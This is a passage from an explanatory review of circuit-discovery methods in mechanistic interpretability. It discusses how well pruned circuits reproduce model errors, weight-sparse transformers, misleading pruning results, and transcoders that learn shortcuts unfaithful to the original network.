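The circuit might disagree with the model's errors only because most of them are near-ties between the two names, which any small disturbance could flip. If so, the circuit should disagree just as often when the model is narrowly right. To test this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer that had about the same gap between the two names' logits.

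For the hand-built circuit under mean ablation, agreement was 94.9% on the matched right answers and 14.8% on the errors. Close decisions therefore can't explain the gap. Under resampling, the figures were 71.3% and 40.0%, so the circuit gave the wrong name on 40.0% of the model's errors but also on 28.7% of the prompts where the model was narrowly right. Much of the agreement on errors under resampling may therefore come from a general tendency to get close decisions wrong, with only a modest part specific to the model's errors.

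Close decisions matter more on the science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the full model on 80.0% of the questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong. On right answers matched to the errors for closeness, however, it agreed only 46.7% of the time. The circuit seemed to reproduce errors less well than right answers mostly because it failed on close decisions, both right and wrong.

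Even after matching, ablation on IOI might push every answer towards the right name by a constant amount, which would flip narrow errors but not narrow successes. Zhang and colleagues tried to cancel such a push by adding a constant in favour of the wrong name to the hand-built circuit's output. They let the constant lower correct agreement by about 0.4 points, and error agreement rose to only 20.4%.

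### What the hand-built circuit leaves out

Restoring some of the missing heads worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the hand-built circuit and selected 63 rules, each of which keeps one head's output at one kind of token position. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement only to between 17.3% and 41.3%, so the choice of heads matters. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set.

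The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so its overall agreement with the model rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. Errors are worth reporting separately because overall agreement barely reflects this improvement.

The added heads also revealed that the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", can affect which name the model predicts, which the original explanation leaves out. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", and the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The hand-built circuit already included the S-Inhibition Heads, but the ablation had removed the inputs that make them promote the wrong name.

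The original circuit may still be a reasonable account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name, but it isn't much help for explaining why the model fails. Even perfect error agreement wouldn't prove that the circuit uses the model's mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a different computation could produce the same mistakes.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

When several circuits pass the same tests, the differences between them may mean very little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model must continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

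The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but this does not appear to reflect a different copying mechanism. Connections found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, which the tests distinguished.

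They also found that the problem with testing heads instead of connections can be much larger. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Which components end up in a circuit can depend more on the algorithm than on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG and a second attribution method found for six tasks in five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared an average of 23% of their combined components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

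### One circuit for different mechanisms

The reverse can happen too. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG in Llama 3.1 8B on a deliberate mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling from the prompt which object was in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
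|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, which suggests that the model handles the tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture scores well on both tasks, and 98% of its connections also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits, but its high scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms.

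Testing on held-out prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because they would contain the same mixture. It protects only against circuits that fit just the prompts used in the search. Rai and colleagues therefore also tested circuits on other versions of the same task, with more names, a different sentence structure or a different subject matter. Circuits often failed to transfer, so a circuit tested on only one version of a task may describe only that version. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on that version but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

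### Necessity tests need a comparison

*MechRL* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning to search for circuits. It uses a remove-only test to guard against agents that earn a high score without finding the real mechanism. It also checks whether the circuit contains the components human researchers identified, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails the keep-only test.

Removing enough of any model will break it, so a collapse after removal isn't very informative by itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore compared each circuit with a random set of the same number of heads and MLP layers from outside it. For most tasks, the circuit passed this test because zeroing it did more damage than zeroing the random set.

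Results were much worse on a second comparison, which zeroed the circuit for one task and measured accuracy on another. With EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With the second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The differences were small because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the model needs for almost everything. Experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

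Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific. Zeroing one of these circuits damaged its own task far more than the other tasks. But the circuits varied widely from prompt to prompt. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any single prompt.

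## Does training a sparse model rescue the test?

So many circuits can pass the same test partly because a dense model has an enormous number of components and connections to choose from. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice either by training a language model with almost all of its weights at zero, or by training a sparse imitation of an existing model's MLP layers and pruning the imitation.

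### Training with almost no weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI take the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads, computes or writes.

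They then searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their components are as small as possible: single neurons, and single entries of the vectors that a layer reads, writes or uses in attention. A learned mask keeps or removes each component on all prompts and at all tokens, and a removed component takes its average over the pretraining data. The search minimises

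task loss + c × (number of components kept)

where c sets the price of a component. They report the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Before measuring the loss, they fit a scale and a shift to the pruned model's logits, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

The task loss rewards right answers, whether or not the full model gives them or reaches them in the same way. This is even looser than the pruning objective for ReLU networks, which was to preserve the original response. Gao and colleagues also tried choosing components by gradient attribution, which produced much larger circuits at every loss. But in ReLU networks, attribution kept dead neurons out of the pathway, so the smaller circuits aren't necessarily more faithful.

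### What the circuits look like

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect them all.

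A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This explanation predicts two mistakes. In a very long nested list, the signal should be so diluted that the model closes only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two. The model makes both mistakes, and Gao and colleagues confirmed the first in the unpruned model. I trust that result more than any score from the pruning test, because it confirms a prediction about the intact network.

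The bracket circuit needed some manual repair, however. The researchers removed the contribution of another attention layer, which amplifies the averaged signal, and scaled up the original signal to compensate. They checked on ordinary code that the layer's contribution was nearly redundant. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the signal raised the loss by only 0.0007.

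Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this gap may arise because Gao and colleagues measure size by counting connections (nonzero weights between retained components). In a dense model, almost every pair of components that can connect has a nonzero weight, so a dense circuit has more connections than a sparse circuit with the same number of components.

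Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task. *Sparse Transformer* extended its tests to 16 prompts, using a separate 20-neuron circuit for each. The average keep-only score was 1.01, and removing the circuit typically left about 12% of the right token's probability. For some prompts, though, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, yet removing it left much of the probability, which suggests that even a sparse model can have backup pathways supporting the same token.

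### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model wider lowered its loss and improved its circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble getting beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

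Deleting weights from a trained dense model would take much less compute than training a sparse one, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on vision transformers. Circuits in the original model contained 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and circuits in the pruned models contained 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. The pruned models also lost more accuracy when the experimenters ablated random components. The differences are small and come from image models, but they suggest that a network must be trained under the sparsity constraint to develop small circuits.

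### Circuits for a task the model doesn't do

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the resampling standard in *Causal scrubbing*. They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but learning a mask means searching through an enormous number of ablations for the ones that help.

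A replication in February 2026 suggests that this matters. It used sparse models trained on simple English stories and counted components instead of connections. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified IOI task with "him" or "her", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on the first two tasks, so the original result doesn't depend entirely on counting connections. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

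Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so the rest of the replication used zero ablation. Four results then cast doubt on the circuits.

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10, so size still carries some information, but a low loss clearly doesn't show that the model had the behaviour to begin with.
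- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained no queries or keys for this head, so it attended equally to every token. It still worked because the values it kept were large only at names.
- **Changed roles.** One component responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. Another classified questions only after pruning.
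- **A different rule.** In the IOI prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore match the first person's gender, as the task requires, or choose the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of new prompts where both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule alone. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these prompts.

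Normalisation accounts for some of this, because it amplified the pruned models' smaller final residual streams. When the researcher froze the normalisation divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But freezing made the IOI circuits generalise better in the larger of two models and worse in the smaller one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

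These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as the replication concludes. They also come from zero ablation, whereas the OpenAI circuits used mean ablation. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but it needed about 100 components for the pronoun task, which is a lot for matching a name to a pronoun.

One reply reported similar problems with another method of breaking a model into parts. If we can choose which of many components to ablate, we can find a set whose effects cancel in the way we need. The reply suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded components, so that a circuit passes only if it works regardless of which of them are present. An adversary would need limits, such as having to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

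### Replacing MLP layers with sparse stand-ins

The second approach uses transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. A transcoder is a wide ReLU network that receives the same input x as an MLP layer and learns to imitate its output:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec f + b_dec

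The entries of f are called features, and there are usually far more of them than entries in x. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ|f|

The first term penalises errors in the imitation, and the second pushes most features to exactly zero. The attention heads stay as they were.

A transcoder also makes connections between layers easy to calculate. If we ignore routes through attention and normalisation, an earlier feature adds its activation times a weight to a later feature's pre-activation. That weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's output vector and the later feature's input vector, and it is the same for every prompt.

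Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic. Each feature still reads from one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷₗ = Σ Wₖ→ₗ fₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

where ŷₗ is the imitation of layer l's MLP output. This collapses a chain of similar features in successive layers into one and makes circuits shorter. When the largest version replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model, it gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

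### What does pruning a stand-in test?

For a single layer, we can write the original output as

MLP(x) = kept features + removed features + constant + e(x)

where e(x) is the reconstruction error. Pruning tests whether we can do without the removed features. It doesn't test the error, and there are two ways to handle it, neither of them satisfactory.

Suppose an MLP layer adds 10 to a logit difference. Three features account for 5, 2 and 1, the error accounts for the other 2, and the constant is zero. If we keep only the first feature and leave out the error, 5 remains. But the stand-in gives only 8 even with all three features, so it differs from the original model before we prune anything. If we keep the first feature and put the error back, 7 remains, but 2 of that comes from computation that no feature explains.

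When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add the stand-in's error back and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The stand-in then matches the original's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence of faithfulness, just as it isn't with frozen neurons in a ReLU network. In one comparison, features explained about 80% of the influence entering the nodes of the stand-in's graph, and errors accounted for the rest. Pruning the graphs typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and lowered the share explained by about 20%.

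### How many features does IOI need?

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, pruned cross-layer transcoders for two language models. Their method estimates each feature's effect from how much its activation changes between two matched prompts and from the slope of the output. A refined version gives a bonus to borderline features that work well with those already chosen. The table shows its results on IOI, measured by the usual normalised faithfulness score and by KL divergence from the original model. A feature active at two tokens counts twice.

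| Active features kept | Llama 3.2 1B, score | KL | Gemma 2 2B, score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

An average prompt activates 4,188 features in Llama and 5,190 in Gemma, and even 15 to 19% of them don't fully recover the behaviour. Circuits small enough for people to read in practice, with 50 or 100 features, recover well under half of it. The Gemma scores also vary greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.52. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 ordinary neurons for near-perfect scores on verb agreement, though they studied a different task and model.

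Chen and colleagues also found that they had to keep about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match the divergence of their 100-feature circuits. They conclude that most active features are irrelevant to the task. But 4,000 is about 95% of Llama's active features, and if most of them were irrelevant, it is hard to see why losing a random 5% should do so much damage.

Patching most features one at a time had no measurable effect. On average, only 255 features per prompt had any effect in Llama and 185 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation. But redundancy and compensation rarely cancel an effect exactly, so some of the zeros may have other causes, for example rounding or a feature having the same activation on both prompts.

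Few of these studies repeat their tests with a second baseline. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) did when it compared its sparse units with transcoders on one weight matrix in GPT-2 small. Under mean ablation, its circuits needed fewer active connections than the transcoder circuits, and the advantage remained when the same circuits were tested with zero ablation.

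### The right output by the wrong steps

Even a stand-in with no reconstruction error can use a different mechanism from the original network. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One particular input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the training data. Because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, the transcoder learns a single feature that detects this input and outputs the whole answer, which no unit in the original network does.

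Olah proposes also training the transcoder to match the original layer's slopes. Doing so removed most of the problem in this example, though Olah calls the results very preliminary.

Training gives cross-layer transcoders a further incentive to skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts of the XORs, and a neuron in the second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly.

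A circuit pruned from this transcoder could score perfectly without a second step, even though removing the second-layer neuron from the original network destroys the answer. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes equally large vectors to four layers incurs at most about twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. The example has only 16 possible inputs, which are unusually easy to memorise, so it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are in language models.

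### Are removals free again?

Most connections in a weight-sparse model have a weight of zero, so they carry nothing on any input. This is a stronger guarantee than a dead ReLU neuron gives.

Activations are less straightforward because removing one can change whether another is kept. The OpenAI models keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each place and set the rest to zero. If four components have the values 5, 3, −2 and 1, only the 5 is kept. If we remove whatever produced the 5, the values become 0, 3, −2 and 1, and the second component's output goes from 0 to 3. Mean ablation can also change components that are at zero, because it replaces the zero with the component's mean, just as it does for inactive ReLU neurons.

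In a transcoder, as in a ReLU network, removing an inactive feature changes nothing, but pruning an active one can activate a feature it was suppressing. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are inactive when the model recognises a familiar name. Their graphs leave out inactive features by default, even though the inactivity of these features is part of the reason the model answers. A zero in the transcoder also doesn't mean that anything is zero in the original model, whose neuron activations are as dense as before.

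Neither sparse training nor transcoders change how attention mixes tokens. In a sparse model, each head's attention weights still sum to one, and the bracket circuit depends on this because each extra token dilutes the average. Transcoders leave the original heads in place, and freezing their attention patterns hides why they attend where they do. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the resulting graph traces the predicted "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits that the model attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt".

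### What do we learn about the original model?

With a weight-sparse model, we prune the original network, so there is no reconstruction error. It is harder to apply the result to the dense models that people use. Sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.93 between their losses on individual tokens, compared with 0.94 for two dense models. But models that behave similarly could still use different mechanisms.

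Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. At each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In one test, researchers took a prompt with a double-quoted string and moved the sparse model's quote-type signal towards its value for single quotes. They translated this change into the dense model, whose probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The models had only four layers. The experiments show that a translated signal can steer the dense model, but not that the dense model computes or uses the signal through the same connections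 as the sparse model.

With transcoders, we can make the same change in the stand-in and the original model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the error terms in place and attention frozen in the stand-in. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They treat their graphs as hypotheses to check by intervening on the original model. These checks have the same problems as ablation, but there are far fewer candidates to test.
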